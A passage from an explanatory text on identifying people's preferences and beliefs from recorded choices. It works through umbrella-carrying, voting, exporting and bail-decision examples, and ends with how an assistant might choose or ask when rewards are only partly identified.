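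For example, suppose that $L=2C$ and the owner's umbrella breaks. The only replacement is so heavy that $C$ doubles and equals $L$. The owner used to carry an umbrella whenever they thought rain was at least 33% likely, and will now carry one only when they think it is at least 50% likely. If they follow a forecast that is right 80% of the time, they think rain is 63% likely whenever it announces rain, so they will still carry an umbrella on 38% of days. If they were instead certain of rain on 10% of days and thought it slightly less than 50% likely on the other 28% when they carried an umbrella, they will carry the heavy one on only 10% of days. From the record, we can predict only that they will carry it on between 10% and 38% of days.

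The prediction of the owner's expected loss is tighter. The loss was $0.13L$ a day with the old umbrella and will be between $0.13L$ and $0.20L$ with the new one. It can't exceed $0.20L$, because the owner could keep making the same choices as before. Bergemann and colleagues show that a lone decision maker does worst when they know only what their recorded actions reveal, and that the range for their welfare narrows to a single value as the change in rewards approaches zero.

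All of this assumes the owner will know as much about the weather as before. If the observer allows any change in the owner's information, the owner might carry the heavy umbrella on anywhere from 0% to 60% of days and lose anywhere from nothing to $0.30L$. The observer then gets only the frequency of rain from the record. People may well look at forecasts more carefully when a mistake does more harm, so the observer needs some evidence before treating information as fixed. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for an intermediate case, in which higher stakes can change where people direct their attention but not how much of it they have.

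Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, apply this approach to survey data on the 2017 British general election, where the observer doesn't know the reward either. In their model, voters know how far each party is from their own position on a few popular issues, but may be unsure about the quality of the candidates and where the parties stand on more technical questions. The model doesn't restrict what voters have learned about either.

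Researchers usually assume that voters know everything that matters to them. Gualdani and Sinha estimate their model under that assumption, under the opposite assumption that voters know nothing about the uncertain part, and with no assumption about what voters know. Several conclusions about voters' preferences that follow from the first two versions are unclear in the third. In simulations with known preferences, a wrong assumption about voters' information produced estimates far from the truth.

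They also calculate that if every voter were fully informed, fewer people would abstain and both the Conservatives and Labour would lose votes. These results still depend on the assumptions that voters update by Bayes' rule and that similar voters share a prior. Voters who firmly believe something false about a candidate don't fit the model.

### Exporters who might not know what they will earn

A firm that exports pays a cost now for uncertain revenue. Suppose exporting brings in either \$50,000 or \$150,000, equally often, and costs every firm the same. Each firm has a forecast that is right 75% of the time, and it exports if the forecast is \$150,000. Exporters average \$125,000 in revenue, while the firms that stay at home would have averaged \$75,000. By the inequality above, the cost must lie between these two figures.

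An observer who assumes that firms know their revenue in advance will see some firms pay the cost of exporting to earn \$50,000 and others refuse to pay it to earn \$150,000. To explain both, the observer has to conclude that exporting costs some firms at least three times as much as others, when it costs them all the same.

In 2018, Dickstein and Morales studied firms' decisions to export. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Dickstein and Morales use a more specific model of what firms know to predict what firms would do with information they lacked when they made the recorded decisions. This prediction can help a government choose between paying firms to export and telling them about foreign markets. If most firms sell only at home because they underestimate their export revenue, providing information could be much cheaper than a subsidy.

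However, export records don't show what a firm that doesn't export would have earned abroad. Without that figure, the observer knows only that the cost is at most \$125,000.

### Whether any preference could explain a judge's decisions

Judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial leave the same kind of gap, because the court learns whether a defendant would return for their hearing only if the judge releases them. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether some combination of preferences and private information could explain each judge's decisions, assuming the judge's beliefs are accurate.

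In the simplest version, the judge releases a defendant if the risk of a missed hearing is below some threshold. The threshold depends on how bad the judge thinks a missed hearing is compared with needless detention. Whatever the judge learns in the courtroom, released defendants must miss hearings at a rate no higher than the threshold, and detained defendants would have missed them at a rate at least that high.

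Rambachan proves that any pattern of decisions passes this test if the threshold can be different for every kind of defendant, or if the missing outcomes can take any value. He therefore adds an assumption about what judges care about, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. For example, a judge's threshold may depend on a defendant's race but not on whether they have missed hearings before. Missed hearings can then affect only the judge's estimate of the risk, and all defendants of the same race face the same threshold. If 40% of the released defendants with one kind of history miss their hearings, and at most 30% of the detained defendants with another kind would have, no threshold fits both groups.

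Rambachan gets limits like the 30% from the fact that New York City assigns judges to defendants almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 out of 100 defendants and 9 of them miss a hearing, while a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants and 18 of them miss one. The 10 defendants the lenient judge detained might all have appeared or all have missed a hearing, so between 18 and 28 of any 100 such defendants would miss one if all were released. Therefore between 9 and 19 of the 40 defendants the strict judge detained would have missed a hearing, or 22.5% to 47.5%.

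Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made decisions that no allowed preference and no private information can explain. These judges make errors on defendants at the two ends of the risk range, distinguishing too little between people who are predictably likely to return to court and people who are predictably unlikely to. Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier compared the city's judges with an algorithm, pooling all the judges. According to Rambachan, their conclusions require every judge to have the same preferences and private information.

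This is a strong result from weak assumptions, but it tests both whether a judge's beliefs about risk are accurate and whether the judge's preferences satisfy the assumed exclusion restriction. A judge who detains people with a record of missed hearings because he thinks they deserve it could fail the test without misjudging risk. So could a judge who worries about new crimes as well as missed hearings. Rambachan finds failures under several different exclusion restrictions, which makes it less likely that such preferences explain the results for the group as a whole, but they may still explain why a particular judge fails.

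### Questions with the same answer under every explanation

The observer can make some predictions without choosing an explanation. In the earlier example where the observer can see the umbrella owner's forecasts, the owner carries the umbrella when the forecast favors rain by more than 2 to 1. The table gives the new switching point for four owners who fit that record, after each of three changes.

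| Owner | Learns that it rains on 30% of days | Learns that the odds of rain this month are double the usual | Has to carry an umbrella that doubles $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.3, $L=7C/6$ | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Prior 0.5, $L=C/2$ | 4.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Prior 0.1, $L=4.5C$ | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Prior 0.5, $L=C$, thinks forecasters exaggerate rain | 4.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

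The observer can infer the product of the prior odds of rain and $L/C$ from behavior, and can therefore predict the effect of any change that multiplies this product by a known factor. Doubling $C$ halves the product for every owner, and doubling the prior odds doubles it. But when an owner learns the true rate of rain, that rate replaces a prior the observer never knew, so the observer can't predict the effect. Only the first owner behaves as before, and the third starts carrying the umbrella even when the forecast favors dry weather by almost 2 to 1.

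A perfect forecast is an exception among changes in information, because all four owners would respond to it in the same way, carrying the umbrella on rainy days and leaving it at home on dry ones. The observer still couldn't say how much each owner would gain from the forecast.

The café walker's choices allow similar predictions. Suppose a softmax demonstrator with a noise scale of 1 receives a one-time payment worth $\Delta(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it changes nothing that happens later. Each action's value rises by its payment, so the new probability of $a$ is

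$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a')}}.$$

This formula contains no belief, discount factor or long-run value. If the walker sets out on 80% of evenings, a payment worth 1 for setting out tonight raises the probability to 92% under every explanation. The effect of a voucher worth 1 at the café depends on the walker's belief, because the walker can use it only if the café is open. The voucher raises the probability to about 87% for a walker who thinks the café is 50% likely to be open, and to about 82% for one who thinks it is 10% likely.

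Permanent payments also affect what the demonstrator expects to receive later, so the observer needs to know the demonstrator's beliefs $q$ and discount factor $\gamma$. Given those, the prediction is again unique. If $W(s)$ is the amount by which the payments raise the long-run value of state $s$, then

$$W(s)=\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp\Bigl(\Delta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Bigr).$$

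The original long-run values have canceled, but they would return if the change affected where actions lead, as it does when the café moves.

The Danish car tax has features of both cases. Rawat and Rust report on a model in which a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gasoline could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The taxes are known payments, but cheaper new cars also lower the price of used ones, so the prediction depends on what buyers would expect their cars to be worth later.

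### Choosing an action without choosing an explanation

An assistant that has only the 80% and 20% record, and knows that the owner's prior is accurate, can still give good advice on many mornings. If the chance of rain is above 63%, the owner should take the umbrella for any $L/C$ from 0.58 to 9.33. If the chance is below about 10%, the owner should leave it at home. Between those figures, the advice depends on the ratio.

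On a morning with a 30% chance of rain, the assistant could choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most the owner could lose compared with the better choice. If we set $C=1$, the worst-case regret is about 0.53 for carrying the umbrella and 2.1 for leaving it, so the assistant should advise the owner to carry it. But behavior reveals only the ratio of the two losses, so we could equally well set $L=1$. The worst-case regret is then 0.9 for carrying the umbrella and about 0.23 for leaving it, so the assistant should advise the owner to leave it.

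The answer flips because worst-case regret compares one possible owner's loss with another's, and the assistant can't put those losses on a common scale without a normative assumption. Rambachan can compare worst cases because he sets the scale himself, as a weighted average of missed hearings and detentions. By that measure, letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges make predictable errors never does worse than the judges and improves the worst case by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case makes the worst case up to 25% worse under some weights.

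Averaging over the set has the same problem. If the assistant treats every value of $L/C$ in the range as equally likely and sets $C=1$, the average $L$ is about 5 and carrying is better. If it treats every value of $C/L$ as equally likely and sets $L=1$, the average $C$ is about 0.9 and leaving is better. If the assistant also doubts that the owner is rational, the set contains the negative of every reward, and no policy can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret.

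Asking the owner is usually better. The assistant could say, "If you knew the chance of rain was 30%, would you take the umbrella?" The question supplies the probability, so the answer doesn't depend on the owner's prior. A "yes" means that $L/C$ is at least 7/3, so the assistant can recommend the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is higher than 30%. The assistant could also tell the owner the chance of rain and let them decide, which doesn't require knowing $L/C$. Both approaches assume that the owner trusts the number and can reason with it. They don't help with decisions that the assistant must make alone, or with an owner who can't answer, such as a laboratory animal.

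### Whether the sets are too wide to use

Someone deciding whether to build a covered walkway wants a single number, so a method that returns one will seem more useful than a range from 0.58 to 9.33. The table shows where such single numbers come from, using the same record each time.

| Assumption about the owner | $L/C$ |
|---|---|
| Maximizer with an unknown prior | Any positive number |
| Maximizer with a prior between 25% and 35% and accurate beliefs about their signals | 0.46 to 12 |
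| Maximizer with a prior of 30% and accurate beliefs about their signals | 0.58 to 9.33 |
| Knows the weather and chooses by softmax | Exactly 1 |

The last row is precise only because it assumes softmax noise. An observer who has good evidence for that assumption should use it. Otherwise, the wide range is the more accurate report, and whoever is funding the research can use it to decide which extra fact would be worth paying to learn. In this case, learning the owner's prior would help a great deal.

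More varied data can also narrow the range without any new assumption about signals. Suppose the owner tries an umbrella that doubles $C$ and another that halves it, and still carries each on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The inequality must hold for all three umbrellas, even if the owner's information differed between them. Combining the three inequalities puts $L/C$ between 1.17 and 4.67, which excludes the softmax answer of 1. The softmax model also doesn't fit the new data, because it predicts that the owner would carry the umbrella that doubles $C$ on only 6% of dry days rather than 20%.
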